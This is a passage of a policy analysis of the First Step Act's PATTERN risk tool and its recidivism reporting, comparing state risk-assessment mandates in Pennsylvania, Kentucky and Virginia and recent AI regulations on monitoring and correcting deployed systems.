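Congress started the clock when the Act became law, but the system took four years to settle.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| December 2020 | First report due |
| January 2022 | The Bureau begins releasing people on time credits |
| May 2022 | Staff begin using PATTERN version 1.3 |
| November 2022 | The Bureau substantially changes its policy on calculating credits |
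| January 2023 | The Bureau recalculates credits for everyone in custody |
| December 2025 | Duty to report ends |
| September 2026 | Three years after the last releases of fiscal 2023 |

The department told Congress in June 2024 that a true analysis would have to follow people released in fiscal 2023 for three years. The last of them left prison on September 30, 2023, so the follow-up ended in September 2026, about nine months after the duty to report expired. The most recent PATTERN validation came out about 23 months after its follow-up ended. At that pace, an analysis of the fiscal 2023 releases would appear around August 2028.

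The department also reported no savings so far. The Bureau still pays for people it has moved to halfway houses or home confinement, and it still has the fixed costs of running its prisons.

The department partly caused the timing problem by choosing a three-year follow-up period, although most of the men released in fiscal 2019 who reoffended in that time did so in the first year. The one-year follow-up for fiscal 2023 releases ended in September 2024, early enough for a 2025 report to include preliminary results.

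Congress could also have tied the end date to the evidence, for example by requiring reports until two years after the first group scored with a settled tool had completed its follow-up. The lapse of the reports, with so much still missing, was noticed because the GAO audits have no end date.

### The attempt to extend it

GAO asked Congress in January 2026 to amend section 3634 and extend the reports. It warned that the department was unlikely to make them a priority without a legal duty.

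Senators Dick Durbin and Chuck Grassley, the lead sponsors of the First Step Act, had already introduced a bill, *S. 3484* (U.S. Senate, 2025), on December 15, 2025. Its only change would be to replace "5 years" with "10 years" in section 3634. According to Sen. Grassley's office, the reports would then continue through 2030, long enough to cover the fiscal 2023 releases even at the department's usual pace.

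Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, to which the bill was referred that day. As of June 2026, the wtfvote.us bill tracker page *A bill to amend section 3634 of title 18, United States Code* still listed that referral as the latest action, and LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB3484* showed no companion bill in the House. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it by then.

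If the bill passed, Congress would get more reports, but it still would not have asked for a three-year reoffending rate by a fixed date, a comparison group, or rates by race and sex.

For now, any reporting on outcomes is voluntary for the department. The First Step Act Office that the Bureau of Prisons announced in September 2026 is supposed to evaluate "program effectiveness and outcomes", but the announcement does not mention reports to Congress. The department had already told Congress in June 2024 that the Bureau had created a dedicated First Step Act office, partly to improve reporting.

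### The 9.7 percent rate

The June 2024 report counted 44,673 people released under the Act as of January 28, 2024, of whom 4,328 (9.7 percent) had reoffended. Comparing this with the Bureau's general rate of about 45 percent may mislead. The Washington Examiner's *First steps, second terms* put the rate at 9.8 percent, described it as the share arrested and convicted again, and contrasted it with a federal rate of "50% to 80%". The department's figure counts arrests whether or not a conviction followed, and the Bureau's general rate is below the Examiner's range.

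The comparison would be misleading even with the right numbers, because the two groups had different amounts of time to reoffend. The 45 percent rate covers the three years after release for people who left prison in fiscal years 2016 to 2018, before the Act. The people counted in the 9.7 percent rate had been out for anywhere from a few days to several years. If 1,000 people left prison three years ago and 200 have reoffended, the rate is 20 percent. Releasing another 1,000 people today would lower it to 10 percent, though nobody's behavior has changed.

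The department's figures suggest that reoffending rates depend heavily on time since release. PATTERN levels were missing for 4,879 people, many of whom had left prison before the tool existed. The published totals imply that about 35 percent of those without a level had reoffended, compared with 6.6 percent of those with one.

People released under the Act were already less likely to reoffend, since those who leave early on time credits must be rated minimum or low risk. Based on men released in fiscal 2019, a group split equally between those two levels would have a three-year reoffending rate of about 20 percent even without the Act, less than half the rate for all men.

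The Department of Justice told Congress that the 9.7 percent rate was higher than in the previous year's report and would keep rising as people spent longer outside. But the rate had fallen from 12.4 percent in a 2023 report required by an executive order, in which the department counted 3,722 reoffenders among 29,944 people released by January 28, 2023.

These counts imply that only 606 more people reoffended in the following year. Yet 26,222 people from the earlier group had not reoffended and were still at risk, and another 14,729 had joined them. If the 26,222 had reoffended at the rate of minimum-risk men, about 3 percent a year, they alone would have added roughly 800. Late arrest records or a change in how the Bureau counted could account for the shortfall, but the department did not explain it.

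Other errors are easier to see. The table of reoffending by PATTERN level lists the same number of people at each level as the next table, which covers completed activities. These numbers add up to 44,673, but the stated total is 39,794. Another table reports that 95.5 percent of people from minimum-security prisons did not reoffend and that 2.8 percent did. The second figure should be 4.5 percent.

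The percentages by PATTERN level seem plausible, and unlike the validation studies, they cover people the Bureau had scored before release. Reoffending was 2.8 percent at minimum risk, 5.6 percent at low, 21.9 percent at medium and 38.2 percent at high. The rates rise with risk level, as they should if the tool works. The size of the gaps is less informative because medium- and high-risk people may have been out longer, since credits began to shorten sentences only in 2022 and mostly benefited people at the lower two levels.

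### Who counts as released under the Act

The Act lets people leave prison in several ways, and most don't involve PATTERN. The 44,673 people include those whose sentences courts cut under the Fair Sentencing Act, a 2010 law on crack cocaine penalties that the First Step Act made retroactive. They also include people who got compassionate release, people who left sooner because the Act increased good conduct credit, and older or terminally ill people in a home confinement pilot. The rest used time credits to go straight from prison to supervised release.

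The department's 2023 report attributed all 29,944 releases to time credits. That cannot be right, because a year later the department put the total number of people released on credits at 17,381. The risk levels are also inconsistent with the claim. The Act lets only minimum- and low-risk people start supervised release early on credits, but of the 3,722 people who had reoffended, 809 were at medium or high risk and 1,595 had no risk level.

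The executive order called for a count, by PATTERN level, of people released early on credits who were convicted and sentenced within a year. The department instead counted 2,757 people who were rearrested without returning to federal prison, 929 who returned for breaking the conditions of supervision, and 36 who returned for new crimes. The last figure is very low, but it leaves out people serving state sentences, and many cases would not yet have reached a verdict.

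The Bureau normally starts its follow-up when a person completes the sentence, so it does not count a crime committed in a halfway house or on home confinement as reoffending unless the authorities later pursue it. The department argued that this hardly affects its rates, because such placements are brief for most people. But time credits make them longer, so the riskiest months back in the community may increasingly come before the follow-up starts. That would lower future measured rates even if people committed just as many crimes.

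During the pandemic, the Bureau sent more than 13,000 people to home confinement under the CARES Act, and less than 1 percent returned to prison for new criminal conduct. This suggests that staff chose people who could safely go home. But PATTERN was only one of the factors they weighed, and a return to prison for a new crime is a much narrower measure than an arrest.

### Comparisons that adjust for risk

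The best available comparison comes from the Council on Criminal Justice, a think tank. *First Step Act* (Bhati, 2023) estimated how often people released before the Act took effect would have reoffended if their mix of PATTERN risk levels and their time in the community had matched those of people released under it. *First Step Act* (Bhati, 2024) repeated the analysis with another year of releases.

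| | August 2023 | December 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People released under the Act | 29,946 | 44,673 |
| Their reoffending rate | 12.4% | 9.7% |
| Comparison group | Released in 2018 | Released in 2019 |
| Estimated rate for the comparison group | 19.8% | 21.5% |
| Difference | 37% lower | 55% lower |
| Estimated arrests avoided | 2,207 to 3,125 | 3,938 to 4,837 |

In the second analysis, the adjustment cuts the apparent advantage from 35 percentage points to about 12. That is still large, and Bhati found lower rates under the Act at each of the four risk levels.

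Bhati had no data on individuals and had to rely on published totals and several assumptions. The Council on Criminal Justice's *First Step Act* (2024) lists a former acting director of the Bureau and its former research director as reviewers of the 2023 method, though neither necessarily endorsed the findings. Bhati warns that the analyses do not assess the law's impact. People at the same risk level may differ in ways the level does not capture, and the pandemic disrupted policing and courts at different points in the two groups' follow-up. About 54 percent of people released under the Act had completed at least one program, but more motivated people may have been more likely to enroll. Bhati doubts that programs alone caused so large a drop, since the pandemic had slowed the programs.

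The gap between the groups widened from 37 to 55 percent partly because the department's rate fell from 12.4 to 9.7 percent, the drop that its own counts make hard to believe. If the Bureau also missed some arrests, the Act looks better than it should.

The definition of low risk also changed in May 2022. Before then, the low level on the men's general scale covered a narrower range of scores, so a man who left at low risk in 2021 was probably less likely to reoffend than one who would be at low risk under the current cut points. Bhati classified the comparison group with the current tool, so some of the difference may come from comparing people with the same label but different risks.

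### Separating the tool from the rest of the Act

Even a perfect comparison of this kind would not measure PATTERN's effect. Bhati matches the two groups on the tool's levels, which takes those levels as given. The result combines the effects of shorter sentences, programs, good-conduct credit and the pandemic, and a different risk tool might have produced the same drop.

The department also reported that 9.6 percent of people who had completed no recidivism-reduction programs reoffended, compared with 9.4 percent of those who had completed one and 12.5 percent of those who had completed seven to nine. These figures do not support the idea that steering prisoners into programs has reduced reoffending. They do not show that programs fail either, since people who complete many programs have usually served long sentences, and many who completed none were low-risk and had very short sentences.

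The cut points would allow a better test. A man with 39 points on the general scale is rated low risk and a man with 40 is rated medium, though their chances of reoffending are almost the same. If both score low on the violent scale, the man with 39 can earn credits faster and use them without a warden's approval. Comparing many men just below and just above the cut point would show whether the earlier release that comes with a low rating makes people more or less likely to reoffend.

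The Bureau has the scores, release dates and arrest records for this test. It would have to limit the comparison to prisoners who can earn credits, and check whether people just above the cut point were rushing to finish a program to get below it. The results would apply only to people near the cut point, but a small change in the tool affects their release dates most. Section 3634 does not require this comparison, and the Senate bill to extend the reports would not require it either.

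## Evidence from risk tools required by state law

The yearly tests of PATTERN measure its accuracy, which is whether people with higher scores reoffend more often, but not what the tool changed compared with what would have happened without it. An accurate tool has no effect if officials ignore its scores or would have made the same decisions anyway. It can also do harm, for example if officials act on high scores and disregard low ones.

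Nobody has measured PATTERN's effect, and the federal outcome figures combine it with the effects of the rest of the First Step Act. But several states required risk tools before Congress did, and researchers have studied the effects of some of those tools. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, counted 28 states that used risk tools at sentencing and at least seven more where some counties did. Pennsylvania, Kentucky and Virginia are useful to compare because their legislatures asked different things of the judges who received the scores, though the three states' tools are not a representative sample.

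### How to measure what a tool changed

Researchers can validate a risk tool with only scores and later outcomes, but to measure its effect they also need to estimate what would have happened without it. They have mostly used two designs to make that estimate.

A difference-in-differences study compares people a risk tool covers with people it does not, before and after a state adopts the tool. Suppose judges jail 70 percent of eligible defendants before adoption and 66 percent after, while the share among ineligible defendants falls from 60 to 59 percent. Something other than the tool probably caused the one-point drop among ineligible defendants, so the study subtracts it from the four-point drop among eligible defendants and estimates that the tool lowered the jailing rate by three percentage points. The estimate is right only if the two groups' rates would have changed by the same amount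 without the tool.

A regression discontinuity study compares people just above a cutoff with people just below it, as PATTERN's cut points would allow. A jump in sentences at the cutoff comes from the label, so this design shows whether judges pay attention to the tool. It cannot show whether the total number of people in prison changed, since judges might become more lenient below the cutoff and harsher above it.

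A tool that influences decisions can also distort its own accuracy tests. If judges imprison more of the people with high scores, those people have fewer chances to reoffend, and the tool will look less accurate than it is.

### Pennsylvania's five drafts

Pennsylvania's Act 95 of October 2010 ordered the state's sentencing commission to adopt a risk assessment instrument for judges to use in choosing sentences. Most of the section's other provisions were optional. In the version published by FindLaw, the commission "may" build the tool into its sentencing guidelines, and a judge "may" use it to decide whether to order a presentence report, a background investigation that probation officers usually prepare. The definition reproduced in LegalFix's *Adoption of risk assessment instrument* requires only an "empirically based worksheet" with factors relevant to predicting recidivism.

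Pennsylvania took nine years to develop the risk tool that state law required. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) was its fifth proposal since April 2015. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) reports that the commission received more than 100 public testimonies between 2017 and 2019, and that they were overwhelmingly negative. Civil liberties groups, academics and community organizations argued that the tool would reproduce racial bias, and probation officers objected to the extra work. Commission staff told Pruss that the law required them to go ahead, though the idea had had no public support from the start.

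The commission responded by removing the most controversial parts. An earlier version would have shown judges the defendant's score and how it compared with other people's scores. The final version still adds points for age, sex, prior convictions and a few other items, for a total between 0 and 18, but the judge sees neither the score nor the risk category. A small box on the sentencing form reads "Additional Information" if the defendant is at low or high risk and "NA" otherwise. "Additional Information" is advice to order a presentence report, which the commission hoped would help judges find candidates for alternatives to prison.

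The commission also agreed to predict reconviction instead of rearrest, a change the Justice Department has refused to make to PATTERN. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University audited the tool in 2019. The commission followed their advice to drop a separate scale for violent crime, which produced too many false positives, and to raise the cutoff for high risk. It rejected their advice to stop using sex as a factor and to abolish the high-risk category, which they had found inaccurate.

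Under the commission's rule (*Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument standards*, Justia), courts "shall use" the tool from July 1, 2020, after six months of training for judges. The pandemic disrupted the training.

### Judges who ignored the tool

Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five Pennsylvania counties, along with probation officers and commission staff. Nearly all the judges ignored the tool. Two said they consulted it regularly, but neither could remember a case where it had affected their decision to order a report. Five called it "useless" or "worthless." Several asked Pruss to show them where the recommendation appeared on the form, and one phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check whether the county used the tool.

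Judges objected to the tool mainly because it gave advice on whether to order a presentence report, a decision they did not want to change. Some also objected to risk scores in general, but that was usually a secondary reason. Each judge already had a habit of ordering reports in all trial cases, only in serious ones, or almost never. In Philadelphia and Allegheny, the two most populous counties, the reports contained information that a judge could get by talking to the defendant. A report can also take 60 days or more, so ordering one for a low-risk person facing a short sentence could keep that person in jail longer, the opposite of what the legislature wanted.

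The sample is small, since only 17 percent of the judges Pruss approached agreed to participate, and Pruss discloses having campaigned against similar technology. But judges who knew about the tool were probably more willing to talk about it, so the sample may overstate how well known it was. The commission's figures also support the finding, because judges ordered reports at the same rate before and after the tool came into use.

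Interviews can help explain why the commission did not find an effect, though they cannot estimate one. No accuracy test could have exposed the problem, because even a perfect prediction has no effect if judges do not look at the box. Public comment was also limited. It led the commission to remove the features that critics thought most dangerous, and one organizer in Philadelphia called the weaker tool "considerably less damaging." But the commission still had to adopt a tool, so it adopted one that gave judges little they could use.

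### Kentucky's advice to bail judges

In Kentucky, a court employee usually phones a judge within 24 hours of an arrest, and the judge decides within minutes whether the person must post money to leave jail. Since 1976, Kentucky has used points scales to estimate the risk that defendants will miss court or be rearrested. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, on the scale in use from March 2011, scores of 0 to 5 were low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high.

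In June 2011 a new Kentucky law required judges to consider the scores and made release without money bail the default for people at low and moderate risk. Its wording is firmer than Pennsylvania's. The court "shall order" the release of anyone who seems unlikely to flee, miss the trial or endanger other people, according to Justia's *Pretrial release and bail options*. But the judge decides who fits that description. The statute, as quoted in the Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to pretrial release*, requires the judge to consider the risk assessment along with other factors. A judge who disagrees with a low score can therefore find that the person is risky and set money bail.

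The economist Megan Stevenson studied the law's effect in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using records of more than a million criminal cases. After the law took effect, judges set money bail less often, but the share of people released before trial rose only slightly. These changes faded over the following years as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and arrests before trial rose.

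Stevenson compared the trends before and after the law. With this method, anything else that changed at the same time can look like an effect of the tool, and Kentucky's arrest policies changed too. The law also combined a duty to consider the score with a recommendation about what to do with it.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the risk score. Judges already had access to the scores before June 2011, and the scoring method did not change that month, but the recommendation was new and covered only low- and moderate-risk people. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared them with high-risk people and found that decisions not to set money bail rose by 50 percent among those covered. The increase was about 40 percent for people just below the high-risk line.

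Part of that increase came from judges who had previously ignored the scores. Albright estimated that judges were already using them in about 80 percent of cases, and concluded that the recommendation by itself raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent for people close to the cutoff. Albright also checked people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors. Judges could see without the score that these people were low-risk, yet lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

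Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges by shifting some of the blame to its designers if a released defendant commits a serious crime. The findings fit this explanation but do not prove it, since nobody observed the judges' motives.

An earlier version of Albright (2024) estimated that the law raised the share of low- and moderate-risk people spared money bail by 10 to 15 percentage points. If that was a 50 percent rise, the share was 20 to 30 percent before the law and 30 to 45 percent after it, so judges still overrode the legislature's default in more than half of these cases. The 2024 version also found that the law widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges in places with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation.

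### What changed when judges had no say

Kentucky later tried a binding rule. Between 2013 and 2017, it phased in a program that automatically released people with low risk scores who were charged with certain nonviolent, nonsexual misdemeanors. No judge was involved, and they did not have to post or promise any money. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright 2025) compared these people with others arrested in the same counties who did not qualify.

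The automatic program raised the rate of release without any bail condition by 50 percentage points, more than tripling it, and cut the use of money bail by 63 percent. By the figures above, the 2011 recommendation had cut money bail by between an eighth and a fifth. The comparison is imperfect because the automatic program covered only minor cases, but the binding rule seems to have had a far larger effect than advice based on the same kind of score.

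Albright also used the program to measure the effects of release. The eligible group spent over 40 percent fewer hours in jail, while its rate of missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points. Its rate of rearrest before trial rose by 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. For each additional missed court date, the group as a whole spent 26 fewer days in jail.

The increase in rearrests was larger than average among people who would otherwise have had to post money bail. Of those who would not have been rearrested under money bail, 4.6 percent were rearrested when the program released them automatically. Albright estimates that ending money bail spared about ten people a longer stay in jail for each extra rearrest. Whether that is a good trade is a value judgment, but legislators can use this estimate to make it. No federal report gives Congress a comparable figure for time credits.

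PATTERN works more like the automatic program than like the advice to judges. A prisoner's risk level sets the rate for earning credits without any official having to agree, and petitions from medium- and high-risk prisoners rarely succeed. Pennsylvania's main problem, officials who ignore the tool, is therefore unlikely to arise when prisoners earn credits. That problem is more relevant to the last step, because Bureau of Prisons staff have to arrange each transfer, whereas Kentucky's jails only had to let people go.

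### Virginia's target for diversion

Virginia abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. *Assessing Risk*, an article in the journal *Judicature*, explains that the legislature turned to risk assessment to avoid a fiscal "collapse" of the prison system. Judges were to send fewer nonviolent offenders to prison to make room for violent offenders serving longer terms. The legislature set a goal of diverting 25 percent of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison and created a sentencing commission to design the tool.

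The commission studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders and built a points scale to predict a new felony conviction within three years. It tested a first version in six court circuits and introduced a revised version statewide on July 1, 2002. The tool covers people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offenses who have no violent record and for whom the guidelines recommend jail or prison. If the score is low enough, a probation officer or prosecutor ticks a box on the judge's cover sheet to recommend an alternative punishment.

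The commission set the cutoff so that the 25 percent of defendants with the lowest scores would qualify, while Congress let the Attorney General choose PATTERN's cut points. Virginia's approach made the policy choice public and let anyone check whether the cutoff matched it. But a fixed share isn't tied to a level of risk, so the lowest-scoring quarter would still qualify even if defendants became more likely to reoffend.

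Virginia judges do not have to follow the recommendation. They must explain in writing any sentence outside the guidelines, but the recommendation only widens the range of sentences that count as inside them. A judge who sends a low-risk person to prison for the usual term therefore does not have to explain the sentence.

### What happened to sentences and reoffending

Stevenson and Doleac first used the cutoff to test whether judges paid attention to the tool. Nonviolent offenders who scored just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Judges responded to the tool, but they diverted fewer than half of the people it recommended. At the original cutoff, that rate would divert fewer than one in eight eligible defendants, less than half the legislature's target.

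Stevenson and Doleac then compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after adoption, using cases from fiscal years 2000 to 2004. The overall incarceration rate and the average sentence for nonviolent offenders did not change, because sentences fell for people with low scores and rose for people with high ones. The legislature had wanted the tool to free up prison beds, but it encouraged judges to shift prison time from one group to the other.

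If judges had shifted prison time toward the people most likely to reoffend, reoffending should have fallen. Stevenson and Doleac measured new felony convictions within three years of sentencing. They counted from sentencing so that the figures would reflect any crimes prevented by imprisonment. They found no robust evidence of a decline. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) likewise report no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

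The tool may still have had an effect on crime that was too small to detect easily. Near the cutoff, the label changed whether a person went to jail or prison for only about 6 in 100 people. Between 12 and 16 percent of nonviolent offenders had a new felony conviction within three years, so even if jail had prevented all of those crimes, diverting six people would have added only about one reconviction per hundred people. A tool that changes so few decisions cannot have a large effect on crime, however accurate its predictions are.

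Stevenson and Doleac considered other explanations. Prison might have made high-risk people more likely to offend later, offsetting any benefit, but they found that it reduced reoffending on balance for up to seven years after sentencing. They also tried to build a better predictor, but even under ideal conditions it explained less than 3 percent of the variation in reoffending. Both their model and the state's could still sort many defendants by risk, but it is unclear how much that added to what judges already knew.

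### Young defendants and race

The most persuasive explanation is that judges cared about things the tool did not measure. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of crime, so young defendants get high scores. But judges have traditionally been lenient with young people because they consider them less to blame. The table compares the tool's estimated effect on defendants under 23, relative to older ones, with the effect it would have had if judges had followed every recommendation.

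| Change for young defendants, relative to older ones | Estimated effect | If judges had followed every recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of jail or prison | Up 4 percentage points | Up 15 percentage points |
| Length of sentence | Up 12% | Up 53% |

Judges therefore shielded young people from most of the tool's effect, and so gave up some of the crime reduction its designers expected. Whether that was a mistake depends on the purpose of sentencing. PATTERN's age item has no such check unless the prisoner reaches the stage of petitioning the warden.

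Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities across Virginia as a whole, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase in sentences for Black defendants. In the courts where the tool seemed to influence judges most, the gap between Black and white defendants grew, both because Black defendants had higher scores on average and because judges were more often lenient toward white defendants with high scores than toward Black defendants with the same scores.

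Kentucky's judges also treated people of different races differently even when their scores were the same. The yearly PATTERN reviews cannot detect this kind of disparity, because they compare scores with later arrests. It could arise in federal prisons wherever staff have discretion, such as when they grant petitions or record that someone has refused a program. An audit would have to compare how staff treat people of different races who have the same score.

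### A second Virginia tool with the opposite result

Virginia introduced a separate tool for sex offenders in July 2001 that could only make the guidelines harsher. A high score raises the top of the recommended range by 50, 100 or 300 percent. People who scored just above a cutoff received sentences 34 percent longer than people just below it. Yet among people convicted of rape, the incarceration rate and average sentence fell after the state adopted the tool, because judges became more lenient toward people with low scores.

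Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover, which is also Albright's explanation for what happened in Kentucky. They could not test this explanation directly, and the number of cases is small. Still, the commission had meant to lengthen these sentences and on average they got shorter, which is a warning against judging a tool by its design.

### Effects that fade and vary

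In Virginia, as in Kentucky, judges seemed to use the risk scores less as the years passed. Garrett and Monahan (2020), in *Judging Risk*, analyzed Virginia sentencing data and found that use of the tool varied widely. They also surveyed judges, whose attitudes were divided. An evaluation limited to the first year, or to a few enthusiastic courts, could therefore overstate a tool's effect across a state over time.

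This kind of fading may be less likely in federal prisons, because software calculates the scores and the credits are based on them. But the studies suggest that the department should repeat any measurement of PATTERN's effect, as Congress required it to do with the validation.

### What the states did with their mandates

None of the three states seems to have abandoned its tool in response to this evidence. Virginia raised the cutoff for nonviolent offenders in 2004 so that more would qualify for diversion. In 2013 it removed socioeconomic items such as employment, which critics of risk tools often object to because they correlate with race. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the 2013 revision changed incarceration, sentence lengths, racial disparities or reoffending. Since 2009 the legislature has also considered how often judges follow the guidelines when it decides whether to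 reappoint them, but a judge who ignores a recommendation for diversion still counts as following the guidelines.

Pennsylvania's legislature amended the section on the risk tool in December 2019, a few months after the fifth draft, but kept the duty to adopt one. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Risk Assessment* page lists the tool as in effect since July 2020. In testimony to state lawmakers, the Commission described a broad review of its guidelines, partly to make them consistent with its other mandates, including the risk tool. In 2018, lawmakers had also ordered a second tool, for domestic violence cases before trial, but let the president judge of each court decide whether to adopt it.

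Kentucky has kept both the advice to judges and release without a judge's decision. *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview* (Darcy, 2026) still lists the amended statute as one of two main laws on pretrial release. Court staff now score defendants with the Public Safety Assessment, a tool used in many parts of the country, and state supreme court orders authorize the releases made without a judge. According to *Pretrial Release Outcomes*, a Kentucky Court of Justice report on felony cases from January to July 2025, people at low or moderate risk are eligible for these releases, with exceptions for certain charges and past violations. Unlike the earlier program, this one can therefore include people charged with felonies.

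Some Kentucky legislators want to go further. The Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to pretrial release* (2025) would have limited money bail to certain high-risk defendants and created hearings for detaining people judged too dangerous to release. It went to the House Judiciary Committee that February and did not advance. A similar bill in 2026 would have required a validated risk tool, according to a Kentucky General Assembly fiscal note. Its latest step listed in LegiScan's *An Act relating to pretrial release* (2026) is its referral to the same committee on January 20. In June 2026, Glasgow News 1's *Kentucky Judicial Branch reshapes specialty, juvenile and pretrial services after HB 504* (2026) reported that the courts were reorganizing the office that includes pretrial services to fit the funding lawmakers had approved for the next two years.

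## How recent AI laws handle the same problems

Congress and the three states each regulated one kind of prediction. Lawmakers have since written rules for AI in many kinds of decisions, and they have had to settle questions that caused trouble with PATTERN, such as who tests a system once it is in use and what must happen when it performs badly. Four sets of rules are similar enough to the First Step Act to compare with it: the European Union's AI Act, a Colorado law on automated decisions, New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring tools, and a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) on federal agencies' use of AI.

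| Rules | Who re-tests, and how often | What finding triggers a change, and by when | Who can compel it | What becomes public | When the duty ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First Step Act | Attorney General, every year | Whatever the Attorney General thinks calls for revision; no date | Nobody the Act names | The system | Tests: never. Reports to Congress: December 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The developer, continuously, with no set interval | A breach of the Act: correction at once. A risk to safety or rights: users suspend the system | National authorities or, for some systems, the EU's AI Office | A database entry, hidden from the public for law enforcement | When the system goes out of use |
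| Colorado, 2026 law | Nobody | None for the system as a whole | State attorney general | Notices to the people affected | No end date reported; starts January 1, 2027 |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | An independent auditor, within the year before use | None | A city agency, through fines | A summary of the latest audit | When the employer stops using the tool |
| OMB memorandum | The agency, before launch and by monitoring | Poor performance: stop until fixed; no date | The agency's own chief AI officer, overseen by OMB | A yearly inventory, risk determinations and waivers | When OMB withdraws the memorandum |

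Only the EU Act and the OMB memorandum impose consequences for a bad finding about the system itself. There is little evidence yet of how either works in practice, because the EU's duties for high-risk systems have not started and the federal deadline passed only in April 2026. Outsiders have been able to observe only New York City's law in practice.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties start in stages. The strictest apply to high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The law enforcement category includes tools that assess a person's risk of reoffending, and the Act counts the authorities that carry out criminal sentences as law enforcement.

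A tool like PATTERN would therefore be high-risk in the EU if it counted as AI. Under the definition reproduced in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Chapter IX*, an AI system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions. PATTERN's developers used a machine learning method to set the points, but the software in prisons only adds them up. An agency that wanted to avoid the Act could argue that adding up points is not inference.

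The EU AI Act requires a system's developer, which it calls the provider, to manage risks for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify risks, check them against data from actual use, take measures and test whether those measures work. It must also collect and analyze data on the system's performance after release to find any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. A provider with reason to think that a system breaches the Act must immediately correct it, withdraw it or switch it off. Providers must also report serious incidents to national authorities, by default within 15 days, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Post-Market Monitoring*.

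An organization that uses the system has its own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must monitor the system. If it has reason to consider that normal use may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities "without undue delay" and suspend use.

The Justice Department would have held both roles in January 2021, when it published the evidence that PATTERN's weights were wrong. It kept using them for more than 15 months. Under the EU rules, it would have had to fix the weights or explain why they did not breach the Act, and it might have been able to argue that they did not. The EU Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which is hardly more exact than the First Step Act's "statistically validated." Version 1.2 had good AUCs, and the department could have decided on its own that the tool was still adequate.

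Suspending the tool would also have been a crude remedy, because the Bureau would have had no lawful way to tell which prisoners earned credits at the higher rate. A law that orders an agency to stop using a system needs a rule for the people who relied on its results.

The bigger difference is that an outside authority can overrule the provider. If a national authority finds that a system presents a risk and breaches the Act, it can order a correction within a set period of up to 15 working days. This is the only firm repair deadline in the five sets of rules, but it runs from the authority's order, and the Act sets no deadline for the investigation that precedes it. People affected by a high-risk system can also complain to the authority and ask the organization that used it to explain the system's part in the decision.

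To compare racial groups as PATTERN's yearly reviews do, a provider needs data on people's race, whose use European data protection law restricts. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, extends that permission to the organizations that use the systems. It allows the comparison but does not require anyone to publish results by group, which the National Institute of Justice does.

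The same amendment postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. For systems such as hiring tools and tools that predict reoffending, the start date moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, it is now August 2, 2028. Lawmakers cited late technical standards and slow preparations in the member states. They also dropped a planned binding template for monitoring plans, though providers still need to have a plan. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the Commission must instead issue guidance, including a template, by September 2, 2027, three months before the first duties begin.

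Systems already in use get more lenient treatment. A private company's older system comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly after the start date. Public authorities have until August 2, 2030, to make theirs comply. The rule for companies avoids a review of every existing product, but it also gives them a reason not to update old systems. PATTERN's points became less accurate for Black men as the data behind them aged, and the remedy for that kind of decay is a redesign. A company that refitted its model to fix the same problem would take on the Act's full duties, which it could avoid by leaving the model unchanged.

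The 2026 amendment also strengthened the Commission's AI Office. The office has sole authority over the providers of most AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and over the providers of AI built into the largest online platforms. It can inspect premises, order access to a system, and charge a company up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day that it fails to comply. It must publish its decisions on violations. Congress gave GAO no comparable powers over the Justice Department. National authorities, not the AI Office, would have to supervise a prison tool that a law enforcement authority had built for itself.

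### Colorado's shorter law

Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* calls Colorado's 2024 Act the first comprehensive state law on high-risk AI. Colorado repealed it before it took effect. The Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk management program, assess each system's impact every year, and tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that their system had discriminated. Those duties were the nearest American equivalent to the First Step Act's yearly comparison of groups, and the 90-day limit would have been firmer than anything in that Act.

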